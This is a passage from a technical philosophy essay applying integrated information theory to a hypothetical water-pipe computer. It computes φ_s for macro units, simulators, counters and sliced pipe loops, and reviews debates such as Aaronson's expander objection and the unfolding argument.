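| on | off | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| off | on | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| on | on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If we hold B off, A has a 0.05 chance of being on next whatever its own state, so A alone has a φ_s of 0. The same is true of B. For the pair, replacing A's input from B with noise lowers the chance that A stays off from 0.95 to 0.945, a loss of log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.945), or about 0.0076. Cutting both connections doubles the loss. On the cause side, the formula multiplies the doubled loss by the probability of the selected cause, which is only 0.335 because three earlier states are almost equally likely to have led to the present one. The pair's φ_s is therefore about 0.005 ibits. This is tiny, but more than either unit has alone, so the pair qualifies as a candidate macro unit, α.

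A and B have four joint states, which leaves 14 ways to map them onto the two states of α (16 possible mappings, minus the two in which α never changes). Marshall and colleagues try them all. The best mapping makes α on when A and B are both on, and off otherwise. To find out what α does when it is off, they set A and B equally often to each of the three joint states that count as off, and take the average:

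p(α on next | α off) = (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.0028

p(α on next | α on) = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

When α is off, it therefore stays off with a probability of 0.9972. When it is on, it switches off with a probability of 0.0975. The average of these, 0.5473, is the chance probability of its being off. The probability that α was off before, given that it is off now, is 0.9972 ÷ (0.9972 + 0.0975), or 0.911. The intrinsic information on each side is then

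effect: 0.9972 × log₂(0.9972 ÷ 0.5473) = 0.863

cause: 0.911 × log₂(0.9972 ÷ 0.5473) = 0.788

A single unit has no parts to separate, so its φ_s is the smaller of these values, 0.788 ibits, which is roughly 150 times the φ_s of the pair. Most of the gain comes from merging three nearly interchangeable states into one, which makes the past of α much less ambiguous than the past of A and B.

The 2025 revision of φ_s reverses the ranking of α and the pair. α almost never switches on from the off state, so its differentiation is only −log₂ 0.9972, or 0.004 ibits, and this now limits its φ_s. The pair still has 0.005 ibits, so the finer description has a slightly higher φ_s. If the pair is less reliable, α has the higher φ_s again. With an error probability of 0.1 instead of 0.05, α has about 0.015 ibits and the pair still has about 0.005. Mayner and colleagues report that α has the higher φ_s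 when the error probability is above 0.096.

The pair is eligible to count as one unit only because of a small effect, the extra 0.01 that each gate adds to its neighbour's chance of being on. Without it, the pair's φ_s in this state would be 0 and α would be inadmissible, although α would behave almost exactly as before. The result also depends on the current state. When A and B are both on, each depends heavily on the other, and the unrevised formula gives the pair 1.67 ibits against 0.90 for α, so the same two gates count as one unit when they are off and as two when they are on. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, accept a similar consequence for whole systems, expecting the regions of matter that support consciousness to change constantly as their states change.

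### Averages and closed boxes

The mapping for α depends only on how many of its parts are on, not which ones. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) calls this coarse-graining and contrasts it with black-boxing. Coarse-graining works best when the parts are alike and do the same job. A black box contains parts that do different jobs, and its state is the state of its output part at a particular moment. The paper's example is a neuron, which has synapses that receive signals, a cell body, and an axon hillock where the outgoing spike begins. Averaging the states of these parts would obscure what the neuron does. As a black box, the neuron has two states, producing a spike or not, and everything inside it is hidden.

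*Intrinsic units*, by Marshall and colleagues, gives one example of coarse-graining and one of black-boxing. The coarse-graining example has four units in two pairs, and each unit switches on mainly when both members of the opposite pair are on. The highest φ_s for any set of micro units is 0.044. Treating each pair as one unit, which is on only when both its members are on, gives a system with a φ_s of 1.004. The black-boxing example has two groups of four units. The best micro system has a φ_s of 0.135, but reading each group's state from a single output unit over two time steps gives a φ_s of 1.118.

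In the water computer, the layers of a single stretch of pipe are alike, so coarse-graining is the natural way to combine them. The input pipes, cup, drain and siphon of an AND gate do different jobs, so the gate looks like a black box whose state depends on whether water leaves through the output pipe. In 2016, IIT's developers required each part of a box to contribute to the box's output, which the parts of the idealised gate do. They tested integration only for the system as a whole, with partitions that could cut through its macro units. The 2026 rule is stricter, because the parts of a box must have a positive φ_s among themselves, so every part must influence every other, directly or indirectly. In the eight-unit example, a weak feedback connection inside each group makes this possible. In the AND gate, water flows from the inputs to the cup and out, and nothing in the design acts back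 on the inputs, so the gate is not one unit at the level of streams. In a real gate, back pressure or splashing might supply the missing influence.

### Blocking one layer of a pipe

If two layers of a pipe never affect each other, they have a φ_s of 0 as a pair, so they cannot form one unit, even though they touch and always carry the same signal. Treating the stretch of pipe as a black box with the front layer as its output doesn't make them one unit either, because the box would still contain two parts that don't affect each other.

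This suggests a physical test in which each layer is blocked in turn to see whether the other changes. Both directions must be tested because one-way influence gives a φ_s of 0. If no blockage anywhere in the machine affects a different layer, the uncut computer already consists of separate systems, one for each independent layer. There would be no reason to expect exactly two, because nothing distinguishes the middle of the pipe from any other depth until the sheet is inserted.

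Water in a real pipe spreads around a blockage, so the layers influence each other somewhat, but they might still not qualify as one unit. We can see why in a simplified pipe, where the time step is long enough for water to spread evenly between the front and back layers but short enough for most of it to remain in the same stretch. If one layer is full and the other empty, both will be half full at the next step. Whether half full counts as wet or dry depends on the threshold we choose.

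Suppose half full counts as wet, and both layers are now full. If the back were dry instead, the front would still count as wet at the next step. Cutting the influence between the layers therefore makes no difference, and the pair has a φ_s of 0. But if both layers are now empty, water in the back would make the front wet. Replacing that influence with noise reduces the probability that the front stays dry from 1 to 1/2. The unrevised formula gives the pair 2 ibits, compared with 1 for each layer alone, so the pair qualifies. If half full counts as dry, the pair qualifies when both layers are full and has a φ_s of 0 when both are empty.

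| Present state of both layers | φ_s if half full counts as wet | φ_s if half full counts as dry |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2 |
| Empty | 2 | 0 |

(Under the revised formula, perfectly reliable layers would score 0 in every case. Slight unreliability would make the 2s small positive numbers, while the zeros would remain.)

The TPM for this pipe has a row for the kind of counterfactual Bostrom relies on, in which the front is dry and the back is wet. But IIT evaluates a partition in the current state. If the front is already wet, and half full counts as wet, the partition's effect does not depend on that row. A counterfactual can therefore be true of the pipe without making its layers one unit at that moment.

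A pair that passes the test is only a candidate for being one unit, because the description with the highest φ_s for the whole machine might still treat the layers as two units in the same complex. The number of experiences depends on whether the water at different depths belongs to one complex, and it can do so even if each stretch contains many units.

### Half a stream in an AND gate

An uncut AND gate, with no sheet between its front and back layers, allows a more revealing test. If one input stream stays in the front layer and the other stays in the back, they pass without colliding. Each layer has only one stream and produces no output, so each has computed AND for its own inputs. If the streams spread across the full depth before they meet, they collide, and water enters the cup.

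| What the streams do | Inputs to the front layer | Inputs to the back layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at their own depths | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 from each layer |
| Spread, then collide | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 from the gate |

If the streams pass each other, the layers already compute separately, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are wrong to assume that the uncut machine holds one mind. They expect water to mix when there is no sheet, which implies that the layers interact. Their claim that the gate is redundant at every depth does not settle whether the layers interact, because the gate gives the same output either way when both layers receive the same inputs, as they do whenever the machine runs normally.

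Real streams would probably do something in between. Their edges might meet and send a little water into the cup, perhaps too little to count as 1. Pipe length would matter too, since a longer pipe gives a stream more time to spread. A builder could therefore make an uncut machine with nearly independent layers or one with thorough mixing, and both would run the same programs.

Neighbouring layers of real water are never completely independent, because molecules cross between them and collide, and each collision changes the motion of both molecules. This mutual influence doesn't by itself make the layers one unit. In the square of four units, the weakly connected vertical pair had a positive φ_s but still failed, because one of its members had a higher value alone. Whether molecular mixing meets this stricter standard would depend on the thickness of the layers and the length of the time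 step.

If the finest units are molecules or something smaller, a thin layer is itself a macro unit and has to pass the same test as the whole stretch, so the layers may not qualify as units either. Because the water is uniform across most of the depth, a slab of water should have much the same φ_s as an overlapping slab slightly further forward, and there is no obvious reason for the boundary to fall in one place rather than another. The highest φ_s might also belong to small clusters of molecules unrelated to the logic gates. In that case the exclusion postulate would prevent any larger system containing those clusters, including the computer, from being conscious.

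### Whether real water has a best description

Nobody can carry out this search for a real pipe. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, point out that the time needed to compute Φ grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts, even for a single grain. Comparing grains makes the task much larger, because a group of n binary parts observed over t time steps has 2^(2^(nt)) − 2 possible mappings. Two parts over one step have 14, but four parts over two steps have 2²⁵⁶ − 2, a number with 78 digits. The eight-unit example uses groups of four parts over two steps. Marshall and colleagues try one mapping for groups of this size and show that it beats every micro system, but they do not claim that it is the best.

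Barrett and Mediano allow that there may be an answer even if no observer could work it out, because a physical system may "instantiate its own maximisation". Marshall and colleagues accept that in practice their principles offer only "heuristic guidance" about which units to consider, but they think the theory can still make predictions. For example, if the brain's units are minicolumns (small columns of neurons) with a time step of about 30 milliseconds, a change in the timing of spikes should make no difference to experience as long as it leaves every minicolumn in the same binary state. Checking this prediction would test the proposed grain, but it would not establish that the grain has the highest φ_s. No comparable evidence is available for a water computer, which cannot be assumed to have experiences to report.

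Barrett and Mediano's deeper objection is that Φ may not be well defined for many physical systems. They wrote about IIT 3.0, which measured the difference between two probability distributions using distances between states. For units with more than two states, distance can be defined in several ways, and IIT 3.0 gives no basis for choosing one. IIT 4.0 largely avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of one selected state, which requires no distance between states. According to Mayner and colleagues, its measure is the only one that satisfies a set of properties motivated by the postulates. Those properties can still be questioned, and the 2025 revision keeps the basic measure but changes how φ_s is calculated from it.

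Continuous quantities cause a different problem. IIT gives every possible state equal weight, which works for a finite list of states but not for a quantity with no upper limit. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for example, has no exact maximum. You could divide the range into bands, but the result might depend on where you drew the boundaries.

Coarse descriptions can also introduce memory. Barrett and Mediano imagine a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, while an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. The number can fall to the threshold at the next step only if it is just above it. The chance that the record changes therefore depends on information the record omits. To calculate that chance, we would have to average over all the values above the threshold, but there are infinitely many, so no average can give them equal weight. They argue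 that because IIT compares every grain, one grain with this problem is enough to leave Φ undefined.

*Intrinsic units* avoids both difficulties by assuming that everything consists of a finite number of binary micro units, and that their present joint state fixes the probabilities of their next one. To calculate how a macro unit behaves, Marshall and colleagues average over the finite list of micro histories that would put it in its current state, and this average always exists. They defend the assumption by identifying the physical world with its TPM, so there is no deeper continuous reality for the TPM to approximate. This makes the theory consistent, but it does not show that water consists of binary micro units. Physicists describe gravity and electromagnetism with continuous fields, and Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT must be reformulated in terms of fields to fit current physics.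 They also say that nobody has yet computed Φ for any real physical system.

The objection matters less if the layers of water in the pipe cannot affect each other, because a partition then has no influence to remove and any reasonable measure of integration will give zero. But if water crosses between the layers, deciding whether they are one unit requires comparing the φ_s of the pair with that of each layer, and those values may not be well defined for real water.

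## Checking whether the hardware has the causal structure at all

Suppose we settle the question of grain by counting each stretch of pipe as one unit. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy then let us choose any computation that a theory associates with a conscious state and run it on the water computer. This works if the theory attaches consciousness to the computation, but IIT attaches it to causes and effects among physical units. A machine can run a program that describes an integrated network without being integrated itself.

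### Two counters that do the same job

Two small machines show how this can happen. Each has two units and lights a lamp on every fourth tick, so it has to cycle through four states.

One is an ordinary binary counter. Its low digit, L, flips at every tick, and its high digit, H, flips only when L is 1:

next L = NOT L

next H = H XOR L

With H written first, its states run 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. The other is a ring counter, whose units A and B each depend on the other:

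next A = NOT B

next B = A

Its states, with A written first, cycle through 00, 10, 11 and 01. If each lamp lights in the last state of the cycle, the two lamps flash together for as long as the machines run.

The ring counter is the copying loop with one signal reversed, and the same calculation gives the pair a φ_s of 2 ibits. In the binary counter, H never affects L, so cutting the influence in that direction changes nothing and the pair has a φ_s of 0. But each digit does affect its own next state.

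| | Binary counter | Ring counter |
|---|---|---|
| φ_s of the pair | 0 | 2 |
| φ_s of each unit alone | 1 | 0 |
| Complexes | Two, with one unit each | One, with two units |

These values come from the formula before the 2025 revision. If every unit errs one time in ten, the revised formula gives 0.304 ibits for the ring counter, the same as for the copying loop, and 0.152 ibits for each digit of the binary counter. The binary pair stays at 0.

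*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a similar example of three systems that perform the same function but are connected differently. One has a φ_s of 0 as a whole and splits into two complexes. Knowing everything a machine does therefore doesn't tell us how many complexes it contains.

### A computer that simulates four gates

The difference is greater when one machine simulates another. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small networks of Boolean units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them. The computer keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out one after another on the same processing circuit. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main case, in which a computer with 117 gates simulates a target network of four logic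 gates, P, Q, R and S.

The four-gate network is a single complex with a φ_s above 0, and its Φ-structure has many distinctions and relations. The computer reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, but as a whole it has a φ_s of 0, and Tononi and colleagues call it an aggregate of "dust". Smaller parts of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, do have a φ_s above 0, but their Φ-structures are trivial and stay the same whichever network the computer simulates.

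The clock alone is enough to explain the 0. It drives the other gates, but if they can't affect it in return, any set that contains both the clock and other gates is reducible. The water computer's motorised valve is a clock of this kind. A set that combines gates with a stored program is reducible for the same reason if the computer reads the program but never rewrites it. The gates without the clock might still form a large integrated set, so each design needs its own calculation.

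Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even the neurons of our brains, without having our experience. Tononi and colleagues say the result does not depend on the size of either system, though they leave aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones (computers whose circuits are laid out like networks of neurons). Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch are more cautious in an earlier paper, *Consciousness* (2014). They "suspect" that a real computer would break down into many small complexes with low Φ, because each element in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the computer.

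Having few inputs and outputs cannot be the whole explanation, since each unit in the ring counter has only one of each. The result depends on whether the connections allow the system to be cut somewhere with little loss of integrated information. The analysis of the 117-gate computer is based on an actual circuit diagram, but the conclusion about commercial computers is an extrapolation from their modular design.

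### Whether the units have to be hardware

A functionalist can object that this analysis assumes its conclusion. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that IIT seriously challenges simple versions of functionalism, and that the structure relevant to consciousness must be intrinsic to the system, as IIT holds. But it argues that classifying the machine as a digital computer, and then measuring causal power among its hardware elements, brings in an outsider's point of view. An intrinsic analysis should start from the system's own states, transitions and organisation. If the simulated network is part of that organisation, P, Q, R and S may be the right units.

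IIT's rule for grain gives hardware gates no special status, so we can try to build four macro units out of the computer's 117 gates, one for each simulated gate. The register that stores P's state would go into the first macro unit, the register for Q into the second, and so on. But P can influence Q, and R can influence S, only through the same processor. Under the rule in *Intrinsic units*, elements that carry one macro unit's influence cannot also belong to another, so the four cannot share a processor. Each macro unit would also have to be integrated internally, and a register that only stores a state until it is read may not be integrated with anything else.

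This answer works for computers in which the simulated gates take turns using shared parts. It would not apply to a simulator with a separate circuit for every simulated gate, but such a simulator would become a physical copy of the network as those circuits came to influence one another directly. The objection keeps some force in practice because nobody can search every grain of a real computer. The claim that a real computer has no large complex under any description therefore rests on small examples and general arguments about architecture.

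### Three kinds of water machine

The water computer could therefore be any of three machines, and IIT treats them differently. One is a general-purpose computer that runs a simulation of a conscious brain. Another is feed-forward: water passes from inputs to outputs, and no gate affects an earlier one. The third is a replica, with a physical unit for every unit of the brain's network and pipes that carry influence wherever the brain's connections do.

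| Machine | φ_s of the whole | What is there for the sheet to duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0 | Small complexes, such as registers |
| Feed-forward machine | 0 | No complex among the gates |
| Replica | Above 0 | A complex with the original Φ-structure |

Slicing the simulator may split a register that forms one small complex into two registers that each form their own. Any experience IIT assigns to a register is not the simulated brain's experience, and the register would have it even if the machine were running accounting software. Only the replica raises the question Gómez-Emilsson and Percy intend, about one rich experience becoming two. Answering it requires counting the complexes before and after inserting the sheet.

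IIT allows such a replica to be conscious. Albantakis and Tononi, in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), accept that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to ours. Their reasoning doesn't favour silicon over water. But the builder has to do more than match the brain's wiring diagram. If several gates stand in for one neuron, they have to qualify together as one macro unit, so the builder would need assemblies whose parts act back on one another, unlike the parts of the idealised AND gate.

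The difference between a simulator and a replica also matters for an older argument against IIT. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial devices that respond in the same way. The person keeps behaving normally and reporting ordinary experiences, so it is hard to believe that their consciousness fades while they sincerely deny it. IIT need not imply that it fades if each device sits where its neuron sat and exchanges signals with the same neighbours, because the replacement can then preserve the causal structure. But if a central computer calculates every device's response, IIT implies that the experience disappears, although the person's reports never change. Shanahan sees a tension here in how the theory treats self-knowledge, but he doesn't reject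 IIT outright because of it or champion functionalism as the alternative.

### Aaronson's expanders and Tononi's grid

When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss IIT specifically, they don't rely on simulation. Any Φ in their XOR grid, or in the expander graph they mention alongside it, would come from the physical connections between the gates. These examples go back to 2014, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to refute the theory with simple systems that have an enormous Φ, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*.

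He used an early version of the measure. Take n variables, each with a value from 0 to p − 1, and divide them into two groups, A and B. Let EI(A→B) be the entropy of B's next values when A's present values are random and B's stay fixed. Then

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Dividing this by the number of variables in the smaller group identifies the weakest division, and the undivided value for that division is Φ.

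Aaronson's first system treats its n values as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points, working modulo a large prime p. However the system is divided in two, each group then affects the other as much as its size permits, so every division has the same ratio, 2 log₂ p. At the time, Aaronson could find no rule for choosing among tied divisions, which left Φ undefined. He solved this by computing only half of the outputs and duplicating each one, which reduced the mixing but gave a definite Φ of (n/2) log₂ p. With n around 10¹⁴, that exceeds any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the operation is much like one CD players use in correcting errors, and Aaronson thinks nobody would call the system conscious.

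An expander graph can be built as a physical circuit, even though each gate in a real circuit connects to only a few others. The graph has n gates on each side, and any k gates on the left connect to at least min{(1 + ε)k, n} gates on the right, for some fixed ε above 0. Three connections per gate are enough. Any way of dividing the circuit therefore cuts many connections relative to the size of the smaller part. XOR gates work well here because changing one input always changes the output, whereas an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Aaronson also answers the objection that his systems only pass signals forward by noting that the outputs can return as the next inputs, over and over. A water circuit needs this feedback under IIT 4.0, because without return pipes its φ_s is 0.

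Tononi replied in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepts that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious and adds that a plain square grid would be too. Aaronson estimates that Φ for a grid of n gates grows roughly with √n, since halving a grid of 10,000 gates means cutting across about 100 rows. A line of 10,000 gates can be halved by cutting a single link, so a line has a tiny Φ however long it is.

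The grid does not need to be active. In the case Pruss (2024) describes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, every gate sends its output to its neighbours, all the gates are at 0, and nothing ever changes. In the water version, the grid would be dry, so inserting the sheet would not divide any water. The sheet could still alter the TPM, because it changes what would happen if somebody released water into one layer of a pipe.

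The √n estimate uses older or simplified measures, and under the IIT 4.0 formula the grid's dimensions matter. Suppose the grid is made of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when an odd number of its neighbours are at 1. In a grid of two by two, gates at opposite corners have the same neighbours, so four different earlier states lead to all the gates being off. The grid then has 2 ibits of effect information but only 1/4 × log₂ 4, or 0.5 ibits, of cause information. In a grid of two by three, each state has exactly one predecessor, and both figures are 6 ibits. In a grid of 100 by 100, every state that can occur has 2¹⁰⁰ possible predecessors, so the whole grid has almost no cause information, but in a grid of 100 by 101 each state again has only one. The dimensions of an XOR grid should therefore be checked before it is sliced.

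Aaronson thought Tononi was honest to accept that a grid would be conscious, but he considered this conclusion fatal to IIT. They disagree partly about evidence. Tononi argues that science often overturns common sense, and that a theory of consciousness should be tested against facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of lateral connections between the cerebellum's basic modules. Aaronson replies that we grasp what "consciousness" means through clear cases, much as we grasp "hot" through boiling water and ice. He would reject a theory that gets those cases wrong, just as we would replace a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. He also finds the appeal to the cerebellum inconsistent. If we can't assume that a grid is unconscious,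 we can't assume that the cerebellum is either, because it might have its own experience that the rest of the brain never reports.

Patients without a cerebellum can tell us that their own experience has changed little, which supports IIT's account of what contributes to a person's experience. But Aaronson is right that we cannot learn from their reports whether an isolated structure has any experience.

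Tononi also argues from the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience seems empty but contains countless locations, each at some distance and direction from the others, and he proposes that a grid has the causal relations needed to explain this structure. Aaronson objects that an experience of a wall is no evidence that the wall has experiences. He adds that a rope also looks like an ordered series of points, yet IIT denies consciousness to a line of gates. The first objection only partly answers Tononi, who is describing what sort of mechanism could produce such an experience in a brain, where grid-like areas exist. But it does show that his argument assumes IIT's identification of experience with causal structure, and so cannot independently support that identification.

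Tononi, IIT's founder, accepts that a machine that could be physically reproduced with water gates would be conscious. This matters for the slicing problem. But if his account of the wall is right, the machine's experience would resemble empty space more than a human life.

### The same behaviour without feedback

Doerig and colleagues raise a different objection in *The unfolding argument* (2019). They point out that a network with feedback can always be "unfolded" into a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour.

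To unfold the ring counter, we build a new pair of units for each tick instead of reusing A and B. Each pair sets the next by the same rules as before, and we read each tick's answer from its own pair. No pair influences an earlier one, so every set of these units has a φ_s of 0. The chain works only for as many ticks as it has pairs, so unfolding even a short stretch of brain activity would take an enormous network.

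Doerig and colleagues then argue that scientists learn about other people's experience from what they say and do. An unfolded brain would say and do the same things as the original, so no experiment on its behaviour could reveal a difference in consciousness. Measuring its internal activity would not help, because we rely on reports to learn which activity goes with consciousness. IIT's supporters must either accept that the unfolded brain is conscious, which would make their theory false, or deny it, which nobody can test.

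In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), Hanson and Walker design two tabletop circuits that operate the same tollbooth and lift its barrier at the same moments. One has feedback between its components and a Φ above 0. In the other, information passes in only one direction between components, which guarantees a Φ of 0 for the whole circuit. Influence in the binary counter also runs one way, from L to H. Designs like these don't need a new set of units for every tick, so one cannot dismiss the problem merely because unfolding makes a network too large.

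IIT's defenders deny that behaviour should decide the matter. Albantakis and Tononi argue in *What we are is more than what we do* that consciousness is a matter of what a system is, and that what a system does doesn't determine this, so no functional criterion is sufficient for consciousness. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) accept that behaviour and brain activity are essential tools for studying consciousness, but call it a fallacy to assume that a science of consciousness can and should explain only such objective properties and leave out the subjective character of experience.

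On this view, researchers first test IIT on people, who we have good reason to believe are conscious, and then extrapolate to unfamiliar systems. For instance, they can check whether the brain areas that IIT identifies are the ones whose loss removes experience. A critic will answer that these tests also depend on reports, and that an unfolded brain would produce reports that fit the theory equally well while, according to IIT, experiencing nothing. The evidence therefore cannot show that feedback itself is responsible for experience, rather than the functions it carries out in a brain.

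The critics seem right that experiments on human beings leave this question open, but the experiments leave it open for functionalists too. Someone who claims that the unfolded brain is conscious relies on the principle that the same behaviour means the same experience, and has no separate way to check that principle. Both sides trust the reports of ordinary people, but they disagree about how far to extend that trust to machines with a different internal structure. We also couldn't use reports to determine how many minds a sliced water computer has. If the computer is running the mind of someone who insists "I am one person", each half will produce that sentence after slicing, just as the whole machine would have before.

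Unfolding removes a system's feedback, which by IIT's rules takes it from one complex to none. Slicing preserves the feedback because the sheet runs along the pipes, leaving every loop intact in each half, though the number of loops may change. A defender of IIT who accepts that the unfolded brain is unconscious must therefore still say what happens to the replica when the sheet goes in. A functionalist who calls the unfolded brain conscious avoids the unfolding problem but still faces the slicing problem.

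### Whether IIT is a computational theory

IIT is substrate-neutral because it does not require any particular material. It is not a computational theory, however, since two machines can run the same algorithm and have different complexes, as the 117-gate computer and its target do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* accordingly places IIT outside both computational functionalism and the view that consciousness requires living matter.

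We could define "computation" more broadly, to include a list of physical units and how each would respond to every possible intervention. The same computation would then always have the same Φ-structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* similarly allows that any biological feature essential to consciousness belongs in the structure that a simulation has to reproduce. But under the broader definition, a general-purpose computer would not run the brain's computation just by executing the right program, and the claim that a water computer can run any computation would be false.

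For this reason, IIT fits better at the implementation level, where Campero and colleagues put it, than at the algorithmic level, where Gómez-Emilsson and Percy put it. Campero and colleagues also separate objections to computational functionalism from objections to digital consciousness itself. IIT contradicts computational functionalism because, under IIT, running the right program is not enough for consciousness. Digital hardware could still be conscious if its circuits had the right causal structure.

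IIT still faces the slicing problem when it is applied at the implementation level. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect theories at that level to avoid the problem by naming some physical feature, such as the energy in a field, that a slice would divide between the halves. But φ_s depends on the probabilities in the TPM, not on how much water flows, so a thinner replica with the same probabilities has the same φ_s rather than a share of it.

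## Counting conscious systems before and after a complete cut

Take a replica, a machine whose pipes physically have the causal structure that IIT requires, and slice it from end to end. To count the complexes by hand we need a very small one, so let it be the copying loop, built from two stretches of pipe called A and B. Each is wet or dry, and at every step each takes on the state that the other has just had. Assume for now that an uncut stretch is one unit. Before the cut, the loop is then one complex with a φ_s of 2 ibits. (This value and those below come from the IIT 4.0 formula, except where the text mentions the 2025 revision.)

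### Four half-pipes in two loops

The sheet divides A into a front half, A₁, and a back half, A₂, and divides B into B₁ and B₂ in the same way. A₁ and B₁ now copy each other, as do A₂ and B₂, but nothing at the front affects anything at the back. If all four half-pipes are wet, they are certain to all be wet at the next step, compared with a chance probability of 1/16. Together they have log₂ 16, or 4 ibits, of intrinsic information, twice as much as the original loop.

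This larger figure doesn't make them one system. Consider the partition that separates the front pair from the back pair and replaces every signal between them with noise. Each half-pipe still receives its only real input, so

p_θ(all wet | all wet) = 1

loss = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0

The partition severs eight possible connections, none of which carries any influence. A single partition that costs nothing is enough to make φ_s zero, so the four half-pipes are not a complex. The other candidates are the smaller sets:

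| Candidate | Number of such sets | φ_s |
|---|---|---|
| One half-pipe | 4 | 0 |
| The two half-pipes of one loop | 2 | 2 |
| One half-pipe from each loop | 4 | 0 |
| Three half-pipes | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0 |

Any three half-pipes consist of one loop and a half-pipe from the other, which a partition can detach without loss. Only the two loops have a positive φ_s. They tie at 2 ibits, but they share no units, so neither excludes the other. By IIT's rules, there is one complex before the cut and two after it.

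The same reasoning applies to a machine of any size. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, φ_s is 0 unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. No set of units that spans the sheet can meet this condition, so we can search for complexes on each side independently. If each half has the same causal structure as the original machine, the cut doubles the number of complexes.

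The 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues rules out perfectly reliable pipes, but the result still holds for unreliable ones. If every half-pipe copies correctly nine times in ten, the four together have 2.23 ibits of specification and 0.61 ibits of differentiation, but the loss across the minimum partition and their φ_s are both still 0. Each loop has a φ_s of 0.304 ibits.

The table omits one candidate, the original system described in terms of its two large pipes, which IIT's rule for macro units excludes after the cut. We could still describe A₁ and A₂ together as a single pipe that counts as wet when both halves are wet, and B₁ and B₂ likewise. These two large pipes copy each other exactly as A and B did, so they also have a φ_s of 2 ibits. The original system would therefore seem to have survived the cut, tied with each of the two new loops and overlapping both. But A₁ and A₂ no longer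 affect each other, so as a pair they have a φ_s of 0 and cannot count as one unit.

### Why moving in step does not join the halves

It can be hard to believe that the two loops are separate, because they receive the same inputs and always do the same thing. Suppose an observer starts the sliced machine many times, always giving the front and the back the same state. Only 4 of the 16 joint states occur. In the observer's records, the front's present state perfectly predicts the back's next state, which gives 2 bits of information if all four states are equally common.

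The TPM includes the other 12 states as well, because we could set each half-pipe independently. If we make the front loop wet and the back loop dry, the front stays wet and the back stays dry. If we set the back to each of its four states equally often, it will be fully wet at the next step in a quarter of the trials, whatever state we set the front to. The 2 bits came from the way the observer started the machine, and they disappear when we set the halves independently.

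A shared water supply doesn't join the halves either. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy run their sheet down the middle of the pool, but suppose that one undivided tap feeds both loops. While the tap is open, every half-pipe copies its partner. If it is shut, every half-pipe will be dry at the next step. The tap affects all four half-pipes but none of them affects it, so any set that includes both the tap and a half-pipe is reducible. If we leave the tap out of the candidate set, it becomes a background condition. With the tap fixed open, each loop has 2 ibits. With it fixed shut, no half-pipe affects another, so neither loop is a complex. Shutting the tap therefore ends both complexes at the same moment, but they are two separate complexes while it is open.

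If shared noise, such as a passing lorry shaking the machine, causes correlated errors in the front and back, the TPM violates IIT's assumption that units are conditionally independent. Including the source of the noise as another unit fixes this. Like the tap, it influences both loops without being influenced by either. A shared tank would be different if used water drained back into it and its level affected the flow. The front could then change the back through the tank, and the cut would not be complete.

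### The sheet and IIT's partition

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy distinguish their sheet from the partitions IIT uses. They say an IIT partition separates some mechanisms from others, so the two sides have different functions, whereas the sheet creates two independent systems with identical causal structures.

They are right if whole pipes are the units. The only way to divide the set {A, B} is to separate A from B. The sheet passes through both pipes, so it doesn't correspond to any partition of the loop.

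But if half-pipes are the units, there are 14 ways to divide the four of them into two or more parts, even before we consider the direction of the cuts. One of these separates the front pair from the back pair, along the plane where the sheet goes. IIT's definition of a partition allows the parts to be identical, so this division has to be tested, and the calculation above included it.

A partition in that plane still has a different effect from the sheet. Suppose the units of the uncut machine are half-pipes, and water spreads across the full depth as it moves from one stretch to the next. Each half of B then becomes wet if either half of A was wet, and vice versa. The whole machine is currently dry and, without interference, will stay dry with a probability of 1. IIT's partition replaces the signal each half-pipe receives from the other side with a random one, so each has an even chance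 of becoming wet. The probability that all four stay dry falls to 1/16, a loss of 4 ibits. The physical sheet stops water from crossing without adding noise, so the machine still stays dry with a probability of 1.

Testing the partition measures how much the influence across the plane contributes to what the machine does, whereas the sheet removes that influence. Testing the same partition again with the sheet in place gives a loss of 0. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are therefore right that inserting a sheet differs from making an IIT partition. However, their reason holds only for whole pipes and does not imply that IIT cannot be applied to a division into matching halves.

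### Whether each half has the original's Φ

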